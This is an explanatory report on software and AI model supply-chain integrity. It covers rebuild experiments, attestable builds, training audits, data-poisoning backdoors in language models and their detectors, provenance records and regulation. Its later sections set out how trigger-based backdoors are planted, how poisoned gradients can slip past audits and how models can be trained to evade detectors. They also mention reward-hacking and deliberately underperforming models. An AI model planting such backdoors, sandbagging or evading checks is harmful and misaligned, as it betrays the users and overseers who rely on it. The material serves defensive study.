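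Developers may find it difficult to check signatures. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (2026) studied usability problems reported for five signing tools and found that verification was among the areas with the most problems.

Developers also increasingly let AI coding assistants choose packages. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) reports 2,114 trials in which researchers recorded what assistants did before installing research software. The assistants never verified a signature or an attestation. The release was signed in 384 of the trials, and in half of those the signature came from the wrong issuer. The assistants opened the signature or its key in three of these 384 trials but never ran the check that would have shown whether the signature was genuine.

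## Experiments in rebuilding software and protecting the build

A user who checks every attestation still relies on what the original build service recorded. An independent rebuild gives evidence from outside that service. Someone builds the same source on separate infrastructure and compares the result with the published artifact. If the same inputs always produce the same bytes, a mismatch means something changed the artifact during or after the original build.

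A rebuild could reveal the malicious test library in the client package only if it used a clean version of that library. A rebuilder who copied the original build's exact dependencies would load the malicious version too, and would probably report a match. Using older versions would avoid the malware, but might also introduce harmless differences between the rebuilt package and the original.

### Rebuilding 34,005 packages

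Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, measured how often an outsider can rebuild a package using only public information. They took the latest release of 34,005 packages from npm, PyPI, Crates.io (for the Rust language) and RubyGems (for Ruby). Their program, AVP, works in three stages:

1. It looks for the source. If the package has an attestation, AVP takes the repository and commit from it, and Crates.io packages often contain a file that names the commit. Otherwise AVP looks for a tag with the right version number, then for a commit from around the upload date that mentions the version, and finally takes the last commit before the upload.
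2. It works out the build tools and dependencies from the project's configuration files and builds the package with the registry's standard commands. It doesn't run the project's own release workflow, because an attacker may have compromised it.
3. It compares the new package with the published one.

AVP accepts three levels of match. At the strictest level, the two packages are identical byte for byte. At the next, the files and their contents are the same, but archive details such as timestamps or file order differ. At the loosest, the packages differ only in files and fields on a fixed list that Solarin and colleagues judged unable to affect how the code runs, such as generated package descriptions.

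For packages without attestations, the results were as follows. The last column multiplies the other two.

| Registry | Rebuild completed | Matched, of those completed | Matched, of all attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

Even these figures make the registries look better than they are, because the study excluded packages with no link to a public repository. Those made up between 14.7% and 42.4% of all packages, depending on the registry.

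Finding out what the original build had done was a bigger obstacle than randomness in the builds. AVP built every package twice, and at least 93% of the pairs in each registry were identical. Solarin and colleagues examined 134 packages that had attestations but whose rebuilds did not match exactly, and identified 185 causes. The most common, with 47 cases, was a different version of a build tool or dependency. One Python package was originally built with version 3.2.3 of the tool Cython, but the rebuild installed 3.2.6, which generated different code. In 38 cases the project's workflow had changed the source before building it, and in 28 it had generated extra files. An AI coding agent did most of this analysis. It tested each suspected cause by correcting it and rebuilding, which can identify a contributing cause but doesn't show that it was the only one.

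Running each project's own workflow improved the result for five of the 210 packages tested. Only one of the five changed from a mismatch to an exact match, because its workflow specified a tool version that AVP had inferred incorrectly.

### Why attestations helped so little

Only 2.0 to 6.6% of packages had attestations, depending on the registry, but rebuilding worked much better for these packages. On npm, AVP completed 72.4% of their rebuilds, and 73.2% of the completed rebuilds matched.

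But most of the advantage came from the kind of project that adopts attestations. Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same attested packages without using the attestations, searching for the source as they would for any other package. Using the attestations raised the share that matched by only 0.8 percentage points on Crates.io, 1.5 on npm and 3.6 on PyPI, and lowered it by 0.9 on RubyGems. Even without them, the share that matched was 16.5 to 39.9 points higher than for ordinary packages. Maintainers who adopt attestations presumably also tag releases carefully and use modern build tools.

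An attestation mainly supplies the commit, which AVP could often find anyway, and usually lacks the exact versions of the build tools. The commit can also be the wrong one for a rebuild. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) describes this problem in version 1.5.2 of freezegun, a Python testing library. The attestation recorded the commit that started the release workflow, but the workflow then made another commit to update the version number, so a rebuild from the attested commit produced version 1.5.1.

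### OSS Rebuild and the problem of false alarms

Google's OSS Rebuild project rebuilds popular packages and publishes attestations for the results. Solarin and colleagues ran AVP and OSS Rebuild on 600 packages, of which AVP matched 331 and OSS Rebuild 158. The gap was widest for Rust packages outside OSS Rebuild's supported list, where AVP matched 74% and OSS Rebuild none. On supported npm packages, OSS Rebuild matched 46% and AVP 39%, because OSS Rebuild has hand-maintained instructions for projects that transform their code heavily. The researchers developed AVP and set up OSS Rebuild themselves, and they acknowledge that more configuration might have improved OSS Rebuild's results.

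Dietrich and White tested OSS Rebuild on 10,449 popular Python releases that contained no compiled code. It built 5,908 of them, but only 1,131 of the results were identical to the published file. Under a more tolerant comparison program, 4,374 matched, or 42% of the original sample. The success rate therefore depends heavily on which differences the comparison ignores.

Some tolerance is unavoidable, because a rule that raised an alarm for every inexact match would have flagged about four in five of the releases that OSS Rebuild built, and people would soon stop investigating. The tolerant program ignores details such as comments, code layout and the version of the build tool. An attacker might hide a change in something it ignores. Dietrich and White reviewed the program's rules by hand to check that they discard only information that doesn't affect the package's behaviour, but they have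 no machine-checked proof of this.

### TanStack and XZ Utils

Rebuilding is well suited to detecting attacks like the one on TanStack, in which a poisoned cache altered the release build. SLSA points out that a rebuilder on separate infrastructure would not have shared that cache. The malicious packages' attestations named the correct commit, so a rebuilder could have built packages from it without the extra dependency or the 2.3-megabyte file. Even a tolerant comparison should reveal an added program of that size.

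It is less certain that anyone would have acted on the mismatch. AVP matched only about 53% of the attested npm packages it tried, so a failure would have stood out only if TanStack's earlier releases had normally matched. Someone would also have had to finish the rebuild before users installed the packages. A cooldown on new releases would allow time for that, and a registry or install program could refuse a release that failed to match when earlier ones had.

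A rebuild can't detect a backdoor in the source, because both builds start from the same source. An honest rebuilder of keyv would have built the same infected package from the malicious commit and reported a match.

Linux distributions often build a program from a source archive that its maintainer prepares, instead of directly from the repository. The payload of the XZ Utils backdoor was in test files, but Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attestable Builds* that the archive also contained a malicious file that was missing from the repository. A distribution that rebuilt the program from the archive would have reproduced the backdoor exactly. Comparing the archive with the repository could have exposed the extra file, but maintainers routinely add generated build scripts to these archives, so differences were common. If the attacker had put the file in the repository too,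 a rebuild from either source would have matched, and only someone who read and understood the code could have found the backdoor.

### Diverse double-compiling

Two independent builders can also get the same wrong result if they use the same corrupted compiler, as in Thompson's argument. David Wheeler proposed a way to detect this, called diverse double-compiling, which uses a second compiler to check the first. Suppose that compiler A is under suspicion. Its published source is S, and A produces an exact copy of itself when it compiles S. The check has three steps:

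1. Compile S with an unrelated compiler, T. The result, X, should behave as S specifies, although its bytes will differ from A's because T generates different machine code.
2. Use X to compile S again. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with A.

If A has not been tampered with, A and X are two versions of the same program, and both should turn S into the same bytes, so Y will be identical to A. If A contains hidden instructions that insert themselves into every new copy, X will not have them, because T compiled it from clean source. Y will then also be clean and will differ from A.

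The method assumes that compilation is deterministic and that T compiles S correctly. T may contain a backdoor, as long as it doesn't affect this test. An attacker who corrupted both compilers in a coordinated way could still pass the test. Matching outputs also show only that A corresponds to S, so they don't rule out a backdoor in S itself.

Hugenroth and colleagues object that the method does not explain how to obtain a trusted compiler or a trustworthy machine to run the steps on. The Bootstrappable Builds project works on the compiler problem by building modern systems from as little precompiled code as possible.

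### Builds inside protected hardware

Making builds reproducible takes a lot of work. Debian, a Linux distribution that builds its packages centrally, needed twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible system image. Companies that keep their source code secret can't ask the public to rebuild it. Hugenroth and colleagues therefore propose "attestable builds", in which the evidence comes from the hardware that ran the original build.

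They use a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including its operating system and administrators. Their prototype runs on Amazon's version, and a build goes like this:

1. The build service starts a fresh environment from a public system image. The hardware computes hashes of the image.
2. A small observer program starts a sandbox, a restricted area for running untrusted code. The sandbox downloads the source and gives the observer its hash. The observer accepts this hash only once, before any of the project's code runs.
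3. The sandbox builds the software and reports the hash of the artifact.
4. The hardware signs a statement containing the hashes of the image, the source and the artifact.

The signature shows that this image started on genuine hardware and recorded these hashes. The sandbox is necessary because the hardware measures only what it loads at the start. Without the sandbox, a malicious build script could alter the observer and make it report a different source.

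Hugenroth and colleagues built two large projects, the Linux kernel and the Clang compiler, and nine small ones, including five Debian packages that were still not reproducible. Together, the builds took 1 hour 22 minutes on an ordinary machine and 1 hour 34 minutes in the protected environment, an increase of 14%. A stricter sandbox raised the increase to 62%. Each build also took about 42 seconds to start. For a team that already waits several minutes for a build, the delay from the standard version seems acceptable.

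This design protects against malware on the host machine, such as the program that altered SolarWinds's source files, and against a dishonest administrator at the build service, whom users have to trust even at SLSA Build Level 3. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026), written by two developers of a similar system, lists the threats that remain: malicious source code, malicious dependencies, flaws in the processor or its firmware, and attackers who can physically tamper with the machine. Their company makes Kettle, so it had no commercial reason to exaggerate these weaknesses.

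Malicious dependencies matter most for the client package. Kettle requires a lockfile with a hash for every dependency, so it would have rejected the unexpected new version of the test library. However, the lockfile would give the same protection on an ordinary machine. If the company had updated its lockfile to include the malicious version, the hardware would have signed an accurate record of a compromised build. Kettle also has no inner sandbox yet, so by Hugenroth and colleagues' reasoning, hostile code in the build might be able to interfere with the program that writes the record.

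Files from a poisoned cache could also enter the build, because the prototype from Hugenroth and colleagues runs GitHub's ordinary build software and allows internet access during the build. If a workflow like TanStack's downloaded altered files from a shared cache, the observer would still record the correct source commit.

Protected hardware doesn't remove the need for reproducible builds, because a user has to know which image hash to expect. In *Bitwise-Reproducible Kernel Builds for the WhatsApp TEE* (2026), Lilly, an engineer at Meta, argues that such a hash is meaningful only if outsiders can rebuild the image and get the same value. One reproducible image can then support attestations for thousands of builds that aren't reproducible. For software that is reproducible, Hugenroth and colleagues suggest repeating the build on protected hardware from several manufacturers. If the results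 match, a user is safe as long as at least one manufacturer's hardware is sound.

Another approach avoids trusting the hardware. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) describes running a compiler in a virtual machine that produces a cryptographic proof that the compiler executed correctly. The proof would still be valid if the compiler contained Thompson's backdoor, because the compiler would have executed exactly as written.

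### Can anyone rebuild a model?

Rebuilding a model means repeating its training, which costs about as much as training it the first time. Few organisations could afford this for a large model, and even they would probably get different weights.

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the data, but developers can record these and repeat them. Rounding is harder to control. A computer rounds the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If it keeps three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from the left, it gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds up to 101. Different types of GPU, the processors used for training, add numbers in different orders. These small differences accumulate over a long training run, so two honest developers who run the same training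 can end up with weights whose hashes don't match.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) presents a method for removing these differences. The trainer calculates with extra precision, rounds after each intermediate step, and records which way it rounded when the choice was close. An auditor with a different GPU copies those choices. The method produced identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. If the results differ, the two sides compare hashes of saved weights to find the first step where they diverged, and a judge needs to repeat only that part of the training.

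The auditor still has to repeat the whole run. A cryptographic proof would avoid this, but Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove the training of a fairly small image model on a single batch of 16 inputs. Training in protected hardware is faster, but they warn that clients lose all protection if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU.

Checking a model can take more computation than training it, even when the model is tiny. *SciCheck* (2026) reports that checking models with 300,000 parameters takes 1.7 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining them once, because its method includes a full training run for reference.

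### Checking part of a training run

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed to check a training run by repeating only randomly chosen parts of it. The trainer saves the model's state at regular intervals and publishes hashes of the saved states before learning which intervals the auditors will check. The auditors repeat those intervals and compare gradients, the numbers that determine how each training step adjusts the weights. They allow for the small differences that honest runs produce on different GPUs and reject anything larger.

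The researchers tested this on further training of four existing models. The largest was Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, and most tests adjusted about 25 million of them. The auditors wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps when using limits set for the same task, and up to 1.1% of intervals when using limits from another dataset. The check caught every tested case of four kinds of cheating, including skipping part of the data and calculating with less precision than promised.

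A harder test used a trainer who knew the rules and tried to stay within them. At each step, this trainer mixed in a little of a second gradient that pushed the model towards a wrong answer:

`altered gradient = honest gradient + λ × target gradient`

The trainer used the largest λ that would pass the check. With no check, the attack changed 86 of 100 chosen predictions by Qwen3-4B, all of them cases where the model had been nearly undecided. Under OVIG, it changed none. An older method, proof-of-learning, measures the overall distance between two sets of weights. With intervals of 2,000 steps, it allowed all 100 attacks because the total difference it had to allow between honest runs left room for a small, targeted change.

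These results apply to intervals that the auditors check. Su and colleagues calculate that a run of a million steps takes 14.3% more computation when five auditors each check 5% of it, or 25 of 500 intervals. A trainer who cheated in one interval would have a 95% chance of escaping detection, and one who cheated in ten would have about a 60% chance. In another of their tests, altering 100 steps out of 10,000 was enough to change a chosen prediction, so a trainer may not need to cheat often.

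Honest trainers also risk not being paid, because they are paid only if every checked interval passes. If errors are independent, an honest trainer would fail an audit of 25 intervals about 24% of the time at the worst error rate, 1.1%, and about 1.4% of the time at 0.055%, the average rate the researchers found when reusing limits.

Su and colleagues use a deposit to deter the cheating that their audits miss. The trainer pays it up front and loses it if caught. For the 5% audit, the deposit is about $493, which might discourage a company from skipping work to save computing time. To deter sabotage, it would also have to outweigh whatever the attacker hoped to gain, and a backdoor in a hospital's model could be worth far more than $493.

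*ReplayAudit* (2026) describes an audit of a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, which has seven billion parameters. The audited training run adjusted only a small adapter. The verifier drew ten points in the run at random, accepted the first seven and stopped at the eighth, after repeating 34 steps in total. This was a single run, so it can't show how often the method would make mistakes. None of these experiments repeated the original training of a large language model.

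For the hospital's model, an auditor would need the original referral letters to repeat even part of the fine-tuning, and OVIG doesn't keep training data private during a dispute. The company could let a trusted auditor work inside its offices. A successful audit would show that the company had followed its declared procedure, starting from `open-base-model` and using those letters. An honest repeat would also reproduce any backdoor that came from the base model or the letters.

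## Experiments on trained models with hidden behaviour

Suppose somebody slips 300 altered letters into the company's fine-tuning set. Each contains the phrase "seen in the usual way" and is labelled "not urgent", however ill the patient is. The model learns to put any letter with that phrase at the bottom of the list. It ranks all other letters correctly, so it passes the company's tests. The company's AIBOM, model signature and training record can all be correct, because the fault lies in what the letters contain and what the model learned from them.

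Researchers call this data poisoning, and they call the phrase that activates the backdoor a trigger.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for a model trained on much of the web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the percentage hardly matters. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

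At every model size, 100 documents were too few but 250 were enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A supplier's promise that 99.99% of its documents come from trusted sources therefore gives little assurance, because the remaining 0.01% of a five-million-document set is 500 documents.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what the company does. They taught an eight-billion-parameter model to answer harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

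The main experiment tested only one behaviour, producing gibberish, which is easy to measure but not very useful to an attacker. A subtler behaviour might take more documents. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, where the trigger made a model switch to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

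### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Clean data can also have the opposite effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but a model can pick up habits from another copy of itself even through such data. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy on the lists, and it never answered in German.

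They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German.

The researchers' explanation is that the number task and the name always appear together in the poisoned lists, so the model could link German to either. Training favours the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without the German habit, which leaves only the name to explain it. A simple statistical model expresses this as:

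`L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))`

Here `L` is the share of the habit that appears when a prompt contains the trigger, `p` is the number of poisoned examples and `n` is the number of clean ones. `q` measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants `a` and `c` represent how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The researchers set `a` to 50 and `c` to 1,500. With these values, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give an `L` of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises it to 0.76, while adding unrelated data leaves it at 0.03. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the close fit to the 72% result is not independent evidence for the formula.

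A second experiment used examples of a model cheating on graded tasks under an instruction focused only on the grade. A model trained only on these examples gave harmful or hostile answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction. When clean examples replaced four-fifths of the training set, the rate rose to 15.7% under the same instruction but stayed below 5% under an ordinary one.

A company that tests each dataset separately could approve two harmless-looking datasets that create a backdoor when combined. The evidence so far comes from fine-tuning two small language models and training a simple image classifier on data that the researchers built themselves. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) also showed that data that passes safety screening can still make a model misaligned.

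### What the proofs of undetectable backdoors cover

If checking the data is unreliable, examining the finished model may not help the hospital either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some models no practical examination will find a backdoor. It gives two constructions, which rest on different assumptions.

The first works on any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature in the fine details of the input. Only someone with the secret key can make an input that passes, and the classifier then gives whatever answer the attacker wants. People who can only send inputs to the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. This assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy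 to compute but infeasible to reverse. The proof doesn't cover an inspector who can read the weights, as the hospital can, and might notice the added check.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, where the first set of weights is random and training adjusts only the last. The attacker uses the agreed data and the agreed algorithm, but draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. In one version, detecting the pattern would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. Another version relies on the difficulty of a statistical problem called sparse PCA.

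A record of this training run could be accurate about the data, the code and every step. Publishing the random numbers wouldn't help, because they would look genuine. Someone other than the trainer would have to supply them, or the trainer would have to prove they were drawn fairly.

Neither result shows that backdoors in today's language models are undetectable to someone who holds the weights. The second proof doesn't apply to these models because training changes all their layers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites later proofs for larger image models and some deeper networks, but these also assume that the attacker constructs the weights rather than only supplying bad data.

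*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more encouraging result for defenders when the attacker only supplies data. Suppose the secret rule for what counts as a trigger enters training only through the labels on poisoned examples. If the model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can learn it too.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy, the backdoored models followed it with 86 to 94% accuracy, and defenders reconstructed it with 85 to 93% accuracy. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither the models nor the defenders did better than guessing. The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, and the hospital would not know where to find any.

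### Tests of backdoor detectors

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a multi-year programme on finding backdoors in AI models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concluded that statistical analysis of weights works best on small models and becomes much less effective on large ones. It describes large language models as an unsolved challenge. Even after finding a backdoor, defenders can't be certain that they have removed all of it.

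Several newer methods have published success rates:

- Leaked training data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that prompts a model with the special markers of its chat format, which can make it repeat training text it has memorised, including the trigger. The scanner then looks for fragments that dominate the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable.
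- Weight comparison. Khilar compares a fine-tuned model's weights with those of its base model and of several clean fine-tuned models, looking for a word to which only the suspect responds strongly. The suspect model never has to run.
- Prompt screening. *LoRAScan* (2026) checks each prompt as it reaches a model with an adapter and blocks those that seem to contain a trigger.
- Feeding answers back. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) uses each answer as the next prompt, in the hope that the model will stumble on its own trigger. This needs no access to the weights.

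| Method | Success rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked training data | 36 of 41 backdoored models | None |
| Weight comparison | Part of the trigger in 14 of 14 backdoors | 0 of 6 clean models |
| Prompt screening | 98.5% of prompts with a trigger | 3.4% of clean prompts |
| Feeding answers back | 2.16% of rounds | 0.17% of rounds |

The first row comes from Khilar's account of the scanner. Without a correction for differences in training settings, the weight comparison also flagged two of the six clean models. For prompt screening, even a low false-alarm rate could be a nuisance. If the rate held for referral letters, screening would block about 34 letters a day at a hospital that receives 1,000 ordinary ones.

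These rates come from backdoors that researchers planted, mostly of kinds that suit the method. Microsoft says its scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same response. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's first step, drawing text out of the model, on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. Khilar tested the weight comparison only on small models, then attacked it by training eight models to keep the signal it looks for low. The comparison missed all eight, and their backdoors still worked every time.

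*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reported weaker results from a broader test, which used about 800 purpose-built backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. The auditor knew which bad behaviour to look for but had no training data or clean copy of the model. One method tried about 24,000 random word pieces and ranked them by how often they caused the behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. These figures overstate the method's performance, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list of candidates. In one model where the trigger came first, 97% of the random candidates had the same effect, so the ranking was not evidence that it was the trigger. Methods that searched for a trigger automatically never found it. They found other phrases that made the model misbehave, which can also happen with a model that nobody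 has poisoned.

Skilled people can sometimes detect hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026) cites a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams found a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. In another exercise, teams that could see only model outputs failed to identify which models were deliberately underperforming.

### Tracing a poisoned batch

Because no single safeguard is sufficient, Reese and colleagues recommend checking a model's provenance alongside careful choice of data, filtering and monitoring. Provenance is most useful once someone has discovered the poison. Suppose the company receives referral letters in batches from several clinics and keeps these records for four models:

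| Model | Starting weights | Batches of letters | Finished weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral 1.2 | `e6b0...` | `a1f0...`, `b7c2...` | `2c9a...` |
| Referral 1.3 | `e6b0...` | `a1f0...`, `b7c2...`, `c93e...` | `41d8...` |
| Referral 1.4 | `41d8...` | `d450...` | `8b37...` |
| Discharge 1.0 | `e6b0...` | `d450...` | `f215...` |

One clinic discovers that an intruder altered 300 letters before the clinic sent them, and the company matches them to batch `c93e...`. A search for that hash finds Referral 1.3. A search for the finished weights of 1.3, `41d8...`, then finds Referral 1.4, which was trained from those weights and may have inherited the backdoor without using the batch. The other two models used neither the batch nor weights trained on it. The hospital's AIBOM lists `41d8...`, so the hospital knows that it is running an affected model. It could not have learned this from the AIBOM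 alone, which identifies the training data only as "Consented referral letters, 2019-2024", a title that could cover all four batches.

The search identifies models that were exposed to the poison, but some of them may not have a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues showed that the same poisoned examples can create a backdoor in one mixture and have no effect in another. The company would have to withdraw both models or test them with the trigger.

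The hospital could find the trigger in the poisoned batch if it had kept a copy. The altered letters are the labelled examples that Kaneko's defender needs. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, reading a few of the letters may be enough to identify it. The hospital could then search its past referrals for the phrase and find the patients whom the model had wrongly ranked as not urgent.

Good records can also make repairs easier. For some of their experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open language model, from its halfway point. This was possible because Pythia's developers had published the code, the weights saved during training and the internal state of the training program. With similar records, the company could return to the last point before the model read batch `c93e...` and continue training without it.

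For all this, the records would need to contain:

- a hash of each batch in the form that the training program read, with a link to the original files, because cleaning or merging files changes their hashes;
- a hash of each letter, in case the same letter appears in several batches;
- the examples that each run used, and in what order;
- hashes of the starting weights, code, settings, saved states, finished weights and any adapters;
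- the customers who received each set of weights.

The company would also have to keep the data itself, not just the hashes.

Such records work best against someone who poisons data before it reaches the company and can't change what the company records. An attacker inside the training pipeline can control the records themselves. They could let the recording program hash a clean copy of `c93e...` and then give the training program a poisoned one, much as the SolarWinds intruders swapped a source file. They could also leave a batch out of the record, or alter the weights after training but before the pipeline hashes them. In each case the pipeline would sign the false record, just as a compromised build pipeline would sign a false SBOM.

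A log that nobody can rewrite would stop the attacker from deleting an entry after the clinic raises the alarm, but not from making a false one. A separate storage system, run by someone else, could keep its own list of the files each training run read, and the attacker would then have to falsify both records. An auditor who reran the relevant part of the training with the recorded data might also notice that the resulting weights differed.

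## What laws, procurement rules and contracts ask for

A supplier whose pipeline signs a false record may not know that the record is false. Laws can't prevent that, but they can make somebody check the record and punish suppliers who lie. The main instruments stand as follows in December 2026:

| Instrument | Status | What it demands, and from whom | Who checks | If the document is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
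| US budget office memorandum M-26-05 | In force since January 2026 | An SBOM or security statement from a supplier, if an agency chooses to ask | The agency | Contract and false-claims law |
| US medical device law | In force | An SBOM from makers of devices that can connect to the internet | The Food and Drug Administration | Refused application, possible prosecution |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties in force, most others from December 2027 | An SBOM in the manufacturer's technical file | Usually the manufacturer, then national authorities | Fines |
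| EU AI Act | Partly in force | Technical documentation from providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models | Providers, then national authorities or the EU's AI Office | Fines |
| G7 and CISA minimum elements | Guidance | Nothing compulsory | Nobody | Nothing, unless a contract adopts them |
| US defence amendment on AIBOMs | Proposal | An AIBOM from the military's AI suppliers | The Defense Department | No penalty of its own |

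### The US attestation form

Executive Order 14028, which followed the SolarWinds attack, required federal agencies to change how they buy software but put no direct duty on suppliers. The White House budget office carried it out in 2022 with memorandum M-22-18. According to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026), agencies had to obtain a self-attestation from the software producer, on a form CISA had developed, before using certain products.

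A senior person at the company declared on the form that it followed a list of practices, including separating and protecting its build environments and, as far as it could, keeping provenance for its own code and outside components. The form is the closest US civilian purchasing rules have come to requiring isolation, but it was much vaguer than SLSA's Build Level 3, and nobody had to inspect the build server. Agencies didn't need a form for open-source software they obtained free of charge.

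In January 2025 President Biden ordered an outside check of suppliers' forms. Suppliers would have had to send CISA supporting evidence, CISA would have tested a sample, and officials could have referred failures to the Attorney General. President Trump dropped the plan that June. Crowell's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) reports that the administration had withdrawn a directive to write the form into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchasing, and that many in the industry took this as a sign of what was coming.

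The budget office withdrew M-22-18 on January 23, 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, its director, Vought (2026), told agencies to set policies that match their own risks. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. They may keep using the form and write contracts that require a current SBOM on request. For a cloud service, such a contract should require an SBOM of the software running in production.

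A supplier's obligations therefore depend on which agency is buying. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts more uncertainty for companies, which had dealt with a single government-wide process since 2024. Vought still endorses materials made under the cancelled policy, which SC World's *The Trump administration's recent OMB memo walks back important secure-by-design concepts* finds odd, but the materials are now optional, so endorsing them is compatible with cancelling the policy.

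A supplier that knowingly makes a false statement to an agency can be sued for breach of contract or under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses. The Act also covers false statements made with reckless disregard for the truth. A company that described its build process honestly while an intruder was secretly altering its builds would have a good defence.

Medical devices are an exception to the voluntary approach. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires the maker of a device that can connect to the internet to include an SBOM in its application to sell it. If US law treated the referral-ranking model as such a device, the twelve-person company would have to give the regulator an SBOM but not an AIBOM.

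### US defence contracts

The Defense Department can ask for more for particular programmes. Companies seeking work on Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, will need bills of materials with component-level detail throughout their supply chains, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025).

Rules for military AI are less advanced. LawAI, a research group, reports that the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses and guidelines for buying new ones. Biometric Update's *Congress charts diverging paths on AI in FY 2026 defense bills* reports that the House's draft of that act proposed an SBOM for every military AI system. In June 2026, a member of Congress proposed making the department apply its existing SBOM rules to the software behind AI systems,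 so the House's proposal had probably not taken full effect by then.

The same proposal contained the most detailed AIBOM rule so far. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Bynum, 2026) would bar the department from signing, renewing or extending a contract for anything that uses AI unless the contractor first submits an AIBOM. The contractor would also have to be able to deliver an updated AIBOM within 48 hours of a request. The AIBOM would include a hash or similar identifier for each model and dataset, a history of who changed which components and why, and a description of how the contractor approves components for use.

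The amendment doesn't set a standard for approval, so a contractor could comply by truthfully describing a process in which one person approves everything. Congress had not passed the 2027 defence act by early December 2026, so the amendment is not yet binding.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act places a general duty on companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU. CISA lists the Act among the rules that require an SBOM, which manufacturers must include in a product's technical documentation. According to *SBOMs Under Pressure* (Trent, 2026), duties to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents began on September 11, 2026, and most other duties, including technical documentation, begin on December 11, 2027.

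The Act requires the SBOM to cover at least the product's top-level dependencies, while CISA's definition calls for every component. The manufacturer can decide whether to share the list with customers, so the hospital might need a contract to see it. For most products, the manufacturer assesses its own compliance, though some riskier types need an outside assessor. National authorities can demand the file. They can fine a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the main requirements, and up to €5 million or 1% for giving them incorrect or misleading information.

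The technical file must also describe the production process and how the manufacturer validated it. A strict assessor could use this requirement to ask about shared build caches or who approves a release. But the Act doesn't mention isolated builds, a second approver or independent rebuilds, so a manufacturer could argue that it needs none of them.

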